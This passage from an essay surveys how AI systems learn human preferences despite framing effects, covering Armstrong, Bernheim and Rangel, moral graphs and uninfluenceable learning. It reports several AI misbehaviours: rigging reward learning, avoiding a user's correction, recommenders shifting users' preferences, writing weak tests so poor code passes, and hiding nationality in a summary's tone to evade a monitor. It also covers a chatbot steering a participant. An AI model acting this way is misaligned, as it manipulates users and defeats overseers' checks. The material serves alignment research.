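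That assumption is easy to accept and rules out the anti-rational planner, but it helps much less with framing. Suppose developers assume that annotators are as close to rational as the data allow, and measure the departure from rationality by adding the sizes of the two frame terms. In the example with two wordings, every corrected gap from −0.41 to +0.85 then requires the same total distortion, 1.25, so the assumption does not even settle whether A or B is better. Minimizing the sum of the squared distortions would select the midpoint, +0.22, but nothing about the annotators justifies squaring. The developers need a further assumption about which frame to trust, and reasonable people may disagree about it.

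A system trying to recover a stable preference could use people's own views about which of their choices were mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these views vary too. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. People's assessments of their own values also shift with the order of the questions. If the system asked annotators which frame had misled them, their answers could depend on how it asked.

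Evidence about how people decide, and not just what they choose, could help recover their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with an excellent hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because her hand is strong, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she calculated from the cards or from his behaviour, but only if we already knew what the parts of the program represented. This is much harder to know for a human brain.

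The choice of assumptions also determines whether this view protects people from manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that machine-learning systems may already show people manipulative adverts and then infer from their purchases that they like the products. The purchases could mean that the advert made people want the product, or that it distorted their behaviour without changing what they want. A developer who assumes that purchases are rational will count the advert as a success.

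### The same dispute in economics

Economists traditionally judged policies by how well they satisfied people's preferences. Framing effects made this standard difficult to apply, and many behavioural economists responded with what critics call preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without error. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea, describe that as what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

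Infante and colleagues object that this approach assumes an inner rational agent, a perfect reasoner with consistent preferences trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology gives no reason to expect one. In an experiment they cite, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had one wanted $7.12 to sell it. The gap does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, even though owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly.

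They do accept purification where there is an objective standard. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to find the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Some annotation tasks also have an objective standard, such as choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer to a sum.

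For harder cases, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary man who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find neither better overall and feel drawn, like Joe, to the one in front. He makes no error of reasoning by taking it, so his choice depends on the display too. If rationality required him to rank the two, he would have to make up a ranking, and Joe could hardly be said to have had that ranking all along.

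The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification, had already accepted that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) disputes the charges that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence for claims about them. His example is a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. He argues that her concern for her health and her regret are enough to say that she would choose fruit if she were rational, without supposing that a perfect reasoner lives inside her. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply that his defence still relies on an inner rational agent.

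*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to break the deadlock by separating two meanings of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how someone reaches a preference, and purification in this sense requires an inner process that reasons correctly. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes are consistent with each other. On this second meaning, purified preferences are those the person would have if her attitudes were consistent, regardless of how she reasons.

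This answers the complaint about psychology, but consistency settles a choice only when a person's other attitudes favour one side. The woman who regrets her binges has such attitudes. A student who values the mug at $3.12 in one frame and $7.12 in the other could become consistent by adopting either price in both, and few people have deeper commitments that would favour one price over the other.

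## Second view: there is no ready-made preference, so a procedure must settle one

Armstrong thinks that asking for the real values of the people in the reporters survey is like asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 football World Cup, when Diego Maradona punched the ball into the net in one of the matches along the way. People can agree on everything that happened on the pitch and still argue about whether the win counts. Similarly, on the second view, if a person's answer depends on how the question is worded, there is nothing more to find once we know what they say under each wording, and someone has to choose how to settle the matter.

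This view applies only to answers that depend on how the question is asked. Armstrong presumes that some of the 1948 respondents had firm views on press freedom or national security, and a procedure could simply record those. For other cases, he recommends studying the procedure by which people update their opinions rather than the end point it supposedly leads to. Professional philosophers, in his example, often find that principles they accept lead to a conclusion they dislike. They tend to agree on the logic, but some accept the conclusion while others revise a principle, and he thinks which they do is often a matter of chance.

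A procedure can also favour one side from the start. Armstrong points out that people will probably be sober when they decide whether their drunken values should count, so the sober self would be judging a dispute it has a stake in.

### Keeping only the rankings that no frame reverses

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious procedure that ranks one option above another only if no frame reverses the ranking. They call a feature of the situation an "ancillary condition" if it may affect a choice but an outsider judging the person's welfare does not treat it as relevant. Examples are the wording, the default option and the time of the choice. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

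Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices can guide a planner simply because they are the person's choices. They do not claim that these choices reveal a hidden preference. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends the approach on the ground that it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. The first view depends on such assumptions.

Suppose an annotator ranks three replies to a request for advice. A is detailed, B is brief, and C is also brief but vague. In frame 1, the instructions mention thoroughness, and she ranks the replies A, B, C. In frame 2, the instructions mention the reader's time, and she ranks the replies B, C, A.

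| Pair | Choice in frame 1 | Choice in frame 2 | Ranking that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | None |
| A and C | A | C | None |
| B and C | B | B | B above C |

Two of the three rankings disappear. She always picks B over C, so C cannot be the best reply, but A and B both remain acceptable. A developer fitting a reward model also needs a score for A, but the surviving ranking of B over C is consistent with A scoring above B, below C or anywhere between them.

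If we add a frame in which she ranks the replies C, A, B, the last ranking disappears too, because she has now picked C over B. This happens whether she met the frame in half of her comparisons or in one of a thousand.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the surviving rankings never form a cycle, provided the data cover choices from every finite set of options. Someone who trades by these rankings is therefore safe from the trick the experimenter described to Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. To rank more pairs from an annotator's answers, the developer therefore has to declare some of those answers mistaken.

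The framework lets an analyst exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people, and if the developer keeps only frame 1, the full ranking A, B, C returns. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state the reasons for such exclusions openly, and they show how hard it can be to find decisive reasons. For example, suppose someone picks one option a day in advance and the other when the moment comes. We can't tell from the choices alone whether to trust the earlier one, because it is free of temptation, or the later one, because people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them.

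They concede that, across every conceivable situation, choices might reverse so often that they would be almost useless as a guide, but reply that behaviour is usually more coherent. In one example, a shopper divides a budget between two goods, and seeing an arbitrary number changes how much weight she gives one of them. The method accepts every division between the two extremes this produces. As the number's effect shrinks, the range narrows to a single best division. The method therefore gives precise guidance when framing has little effect, but much less when the effect is large, which is when the developer most needs help.

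Keeping only the rankings that hold under every frame offers some protection against influence. Adding a frame can remove a ranking but never create one, so a system could not produce a preference for its own replies by adding a new wording to the old ones. It could still remove a ranking that lowered its reward. If the system controlled which frames entered the data, it could also produce a ranking by leaving out the frame that would have reversed it.

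### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong wants a procedure that gives a complete answer. In a later research agenda, he sketches a way to turn one person's conflicting preferences into a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. He admits that people's preferences do not have this form, but he chooses it because utility functions seem more stable than other kinds of goals when an AI system can modify itself, and because they are easier to transfer from one system or situation to another.

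Armstrong's procedure starts from what he calls partial preferences, which compare two situations along a single dimension with everything else held fixed, as when someone thinks "I wish I was rich". He looks for these comparisons in people's mental models rather than in their behaviour, since he and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. He acknowledges that counting them as preferences is an assumption that no fact about the world requires.

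Nobody has more than a few partial preferences in mind at once, so the procedure has to ask for the rest. Armstrong recognizes that asking a question can create a preference, so he would allow only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that do not put people in an unusual frame of mind or take them through a long story. He would give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious.

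The procedure then groups similar preferences and extends each group to situations the person never considered. A fear of being mugged, for instance, might become an aversion to violence and theft in general. Next, the procedure puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up, weighted by strength. Preferences about other preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. People can also have preferences about the procedure itself. For example, someone who values simplicity could give simpler principles more weight.

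We can apply the weighting step to Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat well and later ordered fast food. Suppose her wish for tasty food has a weight of 3 and her wish for healthy food a weight of 2, so fast food wins. She also wants to be someone who looks after her health. If this wish multiplies the weight of healthy food by 1.4, fast food still wins, by 3 to 2.8. With a multiplier of 1.6, the healthy meal wins by 3.2 to 3. Alice's attitudes are the inputs, but whoever designs the procedure decides how the strength of a wish about wishes becomes a multiplier.

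Timing also matters because the utility function describes Alice at a particular moment, which could be when she asks for help or when she is hungry. Armstrong considers averaging over a period, but he says a short period gives too much weight to passing urges, while a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation.

Armstrong hopes that such design choices will not matter much, and he aims for a result that is adequate rather than elegant. Much of the method is still a sketch. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and the exercise suggested there may be a cleaner way to combine them. One commenter on the agenda doubted that machine learning could extend partial preferences. The commenter wrote that he values positive conscious experience but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong agreed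 that machine learning could not yet do this, but he thought the difficulty arose earlier, when the procedure works out what a person's concepts refer to.

People may also reject the result. Armstrong expects people to answer "no!" when a machine tells them what they really prefer, whatever it has said. He suggests involving them in the construction so that they are more willing to accept it. He also says we might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" a person's preferences towards the utility function, if that function is safe enough. A commenter objected that people who discovered this would trust the system less and rebel more. Armstrong's suggestion is awkward because he designed the method partly to stop AI systems from manipulating people's values. It also shows that a procedure can settle what someone prefers without that person agreeing.

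### What people would want after reflection

Another approach is to ask what people would want if they had thought about it properly. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call it perhaps the most popular account of what AI should optimise. An AI system would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had developed further together and were more like the people they want to be. It would extrapolate these wishes in the way people would want, and act on the result "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere".

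Using informed preferences handles some framing effects well. If someone rejects a treatment when told its death rate but accepts it when told its survival rate, we can show them both figures and ask again. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed preferences as a partial solution. The method works best when people change their minds only because they learn something, since learning more then brings them closer to a definite answer. But they point out that people also adapt their wishes to what is available, and sometimes set out to change what they value, for example by practising an art in order to appreciate it. A person who could take up the cello or rock climbing might come to love whichever she chose, and no amount of information would reveal an existing preference between them.

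The outcome of reflection can also depend on the order in which someone hears the arguments. Suppose an American in 1948 rates admitting Communist reporters on a scale from 0 (keep them out) to 1 (let them in) and starts at 0.5. She hears an argument for admission, about fairness, and one against, about spies, and each moves her halfway towards its conclusion. If she hears about fairness first, she goes up to 0.75 and then down to 0.375, so she ends up against admission. If she hears about spies first, she goes down to 0.25 and then up to 0.625, so she ends up in favour. If she keeps hearing the two arguments in turn, she ends up swinging between one third and two thirds, and her verdict still depends on which argument she heard last.

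Real people do not reason this mechanically, and someone who weighed both arguments together would not have this problem. But she would need weights for fairness and security, and reflection was supposed to supply those. Armstrong raises a similar worry about relying on an idealised person who thinks for a very long time, since that person's values could drift or settle wherever a random walk ended.

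A defender of coherent extrapolated volition can reply that the system should act only where the different lines of reflection agree. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, with orders of reflection in place of frames. The system would then have no instruction on the reporters question, and whoever built it would still have to decide what it does in the meantime. Asking people how they want the extrapolation to run does not solve the problem either, because few of them have a settled view and their answers could depend on how they are asked.

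Klingefjord and colleagues make the more practical objection that nobody knows how an AI system would perform the extrapolation, and that people would have little means of checking whether it had done so. They would rather collect an explicit record of what people care about, which others can inspect and correct.

### Eliciting values in conversation

Klingefjord and colleagues call their record a moral graph. They tested the method on 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three requests that a chatbot might receive. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one came from a parent whose 10-year-old refused to do homework, and one asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The participant then talked with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 about what an AI system should consider when it replies to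 the request.

People often began with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to when making them, then summarised the answers on a "values card". A card lists things to look for when choosing, such as signs of genuine curiosity in a child. These should be things the person finds worthwhile in themselves, not just useful for the choice at hand. Participants could ask for changes before accepting the card, and 97 percent of them arrived at one.

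The researchers then linked the cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. For the homework request, a parent who began by instilling discipline might realise that she had wanted her son to achieve something all along, and that curiosity would better help him do that. If a majority agreed that she had become wiser, the researchers added a link from discipline to curiosity, labelled with the context in which it applied.

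They ranked the values in each context with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which passes support along links. If participants judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and a third value wiser than curiosity, the third value also benefits from the votes for curiosity over discipline.

The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 links, which formed only one small circle. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The values seemed to carry over to other topics, because participants were about as likely to choose a card written for a different request (38.3 percent) as one written for their own (38.2 percent).

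Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the graph could identify expertise without anyone appointing experts. In 60 conversations where people said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". This value rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, though it concerns only one value and one request.

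These figures show that most participants liked the process and its outcome. They are weaker evidence that the values on the cards existed before the chatbot asked, or that different questions would have produced the same cards. Klingefjord and colleagues publish one conversation that suggests how much the interviewer can affect the result. A Christian participant first said that abortion was murder. The chatbot asked her several questions about her life, then offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people of other faiths to follow a false religion.

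The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. She refused again. It repeated the point and narrowed the question, asking whether the card was accurate for only her own conversations with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she answered, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The card contained no such restriction, and the purpose of the study was to combine participants' cards into one shared target.

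The stories raise a similar concern, because Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom. It would be fairly easy to write a story in the other direction, in which a parent who has always followed her son's curiosity notices that he never finishes anything and comes to value discipline. Showing each version to half of the participants would reveal how many links depend on which story people read.

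Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's leanings could affect the stories, and that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people. They hope to replace invented stories with real changes of mind from users' conversations. They argue that in the interviews, a person's past choices are harder to fake than a slogan, because people learn what a value draws attention to only by acting on it. They also found that participants whose first message sounded like a political slogan felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did. That counts against the suspicion that the process converts people against their will, but people gently persuaded by a good interviewer would probably feel well represented too.

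### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should aim to meet "normative standards appropriate to their social roles" rather than anyone's preferences. Everyone a system affects would agree on its standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would aim to meet the standard of a good assistant.

They start from the earlier point that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. In their account, a person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and finally acts. A system that targets the resulting preference adopts one weighting of the values and loses the reasons behind it.

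Sometimes people cannot finish weighing their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can either stay in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it cannot represent her view.

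They accept learning from ratings for some tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check homework, they usually know how to trade off quality against cost or correctness against length, and a single score can represent their judgement well enough. They also observe that annotators rarely report an overall preference. Annotators are usually asked how well a reply follows the instructions, which is a judgement about whether it is good of its kind. They think developers are wrong to treat a score learned from such judgements as a guide to what is good for a person over her whole life.

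A standard for the role can settle what an assistant should do when the user's preferences don't. In Alice's case, people might agree in advance that a good assistant reminds a user once of an earlier request and then does as she asks. The assistant could follow this norm without deciding which of Alice's preferences is the real one, and it would gain nothing by talking her out of her worries. But if developers measure compliance by asking Alice whether her assistant behaved well, the assistant would gain by influencing her answer.

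A method called Constitutional AI already puts part of this into practice. Developers write a short list of principles, and a language model uses them to criticise and revise its own replies or to choose between pairs of replies. The developers then train on the results. As in the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the target is a stated standard rather than whatever reply an annotator likes. The resemblance is weaker when a company writes the list alone, because the people affected have not agreed to it.

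Collective Constitutional AI, a version that researchers described in 2023, tried to close this gap by letting members of the public propose and vote on principles through Polis, an online platform that looks for statements with support across different groups. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the statements that do well tend to be vague, such as "The AI should always do the right thing" or a statement that the AI should be fun. Nearly anyone can support the first, but it does not settle what a model should say to the girl considering an abortion. The missing judgement has to come from the model's training, where nobody can easily inspect it.

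Klingefjord and colleagues compared the moral graph with two Polis exercises, which they ran with 300 Americans each, and the graph did better on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy. These questions were about how people felt about the process. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the comparison does not show whether users would accept how such a model behaves.

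Someone also has to word the principles people vote on, and the wording can change the result. In the surveys that Krosnick and Schuman analysed, answers shifted depending on whether a question said "not allow" or "forbid". The same choice of words could decide whether a principle about what an assistant may discuss passes. Each Polis exercise opened with 25 comments chosen by the researchers, which gave participants their first idea of what a principle looks like.

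Supporters of agreed norms can answer that this kind of framing is at least visible. A reader can object to the word "forbid" in a published principle, but can't see how a wording affected the 50,000 comparisons used to train a reward model. For this reason, Klingefjord and colleagues make auditability one of their main requirements. Anyone can trace a winning value in their graph back to the people who proposed it and the votes that raised it. This answer is partly right, but an auditor can only question the wordings that someone wrote down, and has no record of how people would have voted under other wordings.

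### Choosing the procedure

Every proposal so far leaves someone to make a choice that the procedure cannot settle. Bernheim and Rangel need a list of the frames that count, and Armstrong needs a rule for turning wishes into weights. Consulting the public about these choices would take another round of questions, whose wording and order could also affect the answers.

Armstrong accepts this. He thinks many reasonable procedures would be acceptable and what matters is that they all avoid disaster. He imagines an AI system that ends all meaningful contact between people because contact sometimes hurts. Most people plainly don't want total loneliness, and he argues that a very intelligent system would see this as easily as we do. Even a rough synthesis of preferences should therefore rule out the worst outcomes. A commenter on the agenda drew the related conclusion that if there are no actual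 preferences to find, the task is to model people as they want to be modelled.

The argument is more convincing for catastrophes than for ordinary framing effects. People agree about total loneliness under almost any wording, but a reasonable person could accept either admitting foreign reporters or keeping them out. In such cases it may matter little which answer a procedure produces, so long as people know the procedure and can change it. It matters more if the system can affect the answer for its own benefit. Armstrong warns that a system can rig the process through the questions it asks if it will also maximise the utility function it is working out. Keeping the questions short limits how far the system can push a person with each one, but the system still has an incentive to push.

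## Third view: the learner should gain nothing by influencing people

On the third view, developers should ensure that an AI system scores no better when people's preferences change in its favour. The system would then be like a financial adviser on a flat fee, who may still sway clients but earns the same whichever fund they choose. An adviser on commission, by contrast, earns more when clients buy certain funds.

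This approach does not require anyone to work out what people really want. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out that it would be hard to specify which preferences users ought to have, and they would rather give the system no reason to change them. The people in the reporters survey may have had no settled view on foreign journalists, but we would still rather leave the questionnaire to a system whose reward did not depend on their answers than to one that received more reward for a yes.

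### Why a system would steer its own values

A system that learns values while it works already acts on some values, and these affect what it chooses to learn. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an example based on Eddie Izzard's "cake or death" sketch. A system gives even odds to two theories of what is good, one that awards 1 point for each cake it bakes and one that awards 1 point for each death it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which theory is right.

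Suppose the system can predict that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and three deaths score 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, so it avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would seek confirmation that cake was right, and would give up some points to get it.

Armstrong lists ways a capable system could get the answer it prefers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until people were tired, use ambiguous words or ask leading questions. It could also exploit framing. People react differently to pulling a lever to divert a train towards one person than to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. A system that builds general rules from simple examples could present whichever case leads to the rule it prefers.

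Armstrong first looks for a condition that would remove the incentive to influence people. Careful reasoners cannot expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a known direction, because they would already have changed their beliefs to match. Armstrong applies the same rule to values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the system does, the probability it expects to give each set of values afterwards must equal the probability it gives that set now. A system that knew the programmers would answer "cake" would then already value cake, and would lose nothing by asking.

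This condition is too weak. Suppose the system will be able to make either three of one thing or one of the other, but does not yet know which is the easy one. It expects 1.5 points, because it will make three of the easy thing and has a 50% chance of that being the right thing to make. If a reliable source told it that the right values are the ones that are harder to satisfy, it would expect only 1 point. It would therefore avoid hearing this, even though cake and death would still be equally likely to be the right values. Armstrong strengthens the condition so that it must hold given any fact, such as that cakes are easy to make, but he admits that it is unclear how to build a system that meets it.

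His second solution is to compensate the system when its values change. If it switches from values u to values v, its score becomes

v − E(v if it switches) + E(u if it does not switch)

where E stands for the score the system expects. Suppose a writing assistant expects to score 6 with a user's present tastes, 9 if the user comes to accept vague summaries, and 3 if the user starts checking every figure.

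| What the user comes to want | Expected score | Adjustment | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague summaries | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| The same as now | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fully checked figures | 3 | +3 | 6 |

The assistant expects a score of 6 whatever happens to the user's tastes, so it has no reason to steer them. After the switch, the adjustment is a fixed number, so it doesn't affect which summary scores best. Armstrong proves that such a system pursues its current values as if they were permanent, fully adopts the new ones after the switch, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. The proof requires the system's possible scores to be bounded.

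### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong later studied the problem more generally with researchers at DeepMind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers systems that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. The paper represents the learning process as a rule that gives a probability to each candidate reward function R, given a complete history h of everything the system did and observed. The history depends on the environment μ, which determines how the world responds to each action, and on the policy π, which determines how the system acts.

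A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R given h) = sum over all μ of P(R given μ) × P(μ given h)

A weaker property concerns averages. Write M(h) for the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

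sum over all h of P(h given π) × M(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. If some policy changes this average, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy and yields 10 points, while the doctor's yields 1. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents would say.

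| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, with either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either of them only reveals what was already settled. If all four combinations of their opinions are possible, the child cannot push the average towards banking, but when the parents disagree, the result still depends on which one the child asks. If the child knows that the mother favours banking and the father medicine, it can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

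A system that can rig its learning may even choose an action that is worse under every reward function it could learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother instead of the father, whichever reward function is used. Asking her then gives 9 points instead of 10 under the banker reward function, and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor reward function. The child still asks her, because her answer leads to the banker reward function and 9 points, while the father's leads to the doctor reward function and 1 point.

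Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, relabeling the reward functions in some way, without changing the structure of the process, can make the best policy accept a guaranteed loss of this kind. If the process is unriggable, the best policy never accepts such a loss.

Unriggable learning can still go wrong. In one example, a coin toss determines whether a system plays white or black in chess, and the system normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the system can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. It then gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable, but the system pursues the opposite of what its designers intended.

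The paper also proves that any unriggable process has the same average as some uninfluenceable process, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the matching process may need strange reward functions. For the parents whose answers are independent, it includes one that multiplies the banker's reward by 1.5 and subtracts half of the doctor's.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

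Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining its target through a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under other circumstances. They compare three instructions. A system told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot affect the target. A system told to maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour can write its own reward. A system told to maximise what people would have written in the next hour if they had never turned it on cannot affect the target either. It could still put its own note in the envelope, but that note would not be evidence of what people would have written if the system had stayed off.

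In the general version, designers choose a default policy that the system does not optimise. For each possible environment, they work out which histories that policy would produce and which reward functions those histories would lead to. The system then learns about the environment to estimate those reward functions.

The researchers tested the method in a small grid containing the two parents, some money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. The system lost 0.1 points for each move. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the researchers counted her answer as correct. A standard system learned from whichever parent it asked first, and treated the two careers as equally likely if it asked neither.

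| Parents' answers | Standard system, by its own measure | Standard system, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual system, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Agree, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was certain to favour banking, the standard system went to ask her before collecting the money, because its reward function would change only once she answered. When both parents were certain to favour medicine, it asked neither and went for the money, which was worth 5 points, half of the full 10, while neither parent had answered. When their answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer, so it pursued the wrong career whenever the two disagreed. The counterfactual system did at least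 as well in every case, though partly because the researchers had defined the mother's answer as the right one.

### Removing the incentive in other ways

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) discusses a related problem called feedback tampering, in which a system influences the feedback that trains its reward function. In the paper's example, a robot should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The robot can also step on tiles that change its reward function directly.

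| Design | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Changes its reward function to reward both, then gathers both |
| Judges the future by its current reward function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Judges the future by its current reward function and plans as if it will never change | Does not avoid the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
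| Treats the user's feedback as evidence of the intended reward | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Uses the reward function that would have resulted from a safe default policy | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds |

A robot that judges the future by its current reward function gains nothing by giving itself an easier one. But if it foresees the correction, it has a reason to prevent that correction, because it would stop gathering rocks afterward. The robot doesn't have this reason if it plans as if its reward function will never change.

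Treating feedback as evidence gives the robot a reason to make the feedback more informative. This is usually good, though the robot could end up interrogating the user. The robot also needs a model of how feedback relates to what the user intends, which brings back the first view's problem of separating people's preferences from their errors. The usual models also do not cover feedback that the robot has distorted.

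Path-specific objectives apply a similar idea to one part of the world at a time. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. They train the system to value the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part. To do this, they calculate the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action.

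They illustrate this with a robot that can reach an ice cream by a long path or a short one. The ice cream is worth 10 points by the short path but only 1 by the long path, because it melts on the way. A person standing beside a river is blocking the short path. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and scores 10. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot will take the short path.

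*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this kind of analysis to intention. It shows that, on its definition, a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. A recommender with no such path through its users' preferences may still change them, but not intentionally in this sense.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise some influence rather than just not rewarding it. They train a model on past clicks to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then estimate how much users would have valued the recommended items with the preferences they started with, and with those they would have developed from random recommendations. Adding both values to ordinary engagement penalises a recommender for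 changing people so that they like what it shows them.

They tested this on simulated users. The table gives results for training with direct access to those users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
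| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning further ahead raised engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The items they ended up with had slightly negative value under their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. When the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, the penalty still raised the total from 3.36 to 15.52.

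The penalised recommender trained on the same three measures that make up the total, so its higher total is weaker evidence than it looks. This result shows that a recommender can learn to keep preferences near a chosen reference point, but not that users are better off there. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would manipulate people, and they acknowledge that real users are more complicated than simulated ones.

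### Approving each step in advance

In a more recent design, *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system only on the reward for its current step, so that it has no reason to take a step for the sake of later reward. To keep the system useful on long tasks, an overseer also scores each step by how much it seems likely to help later on. The overseer must give this score without seeing how the step turns out.

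For example, a chatbot might use its first few messages to lower a user's expectations and so earn a better rating at the end. Ordinary training over the whole conversation could reward those early messages. MONA would reward them only if the overseer thought they were useful when they were sent.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too simple, so poor programs passed. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

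In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone. It described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of a Welsh applicant with the same figures, then used the difference to decide. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.

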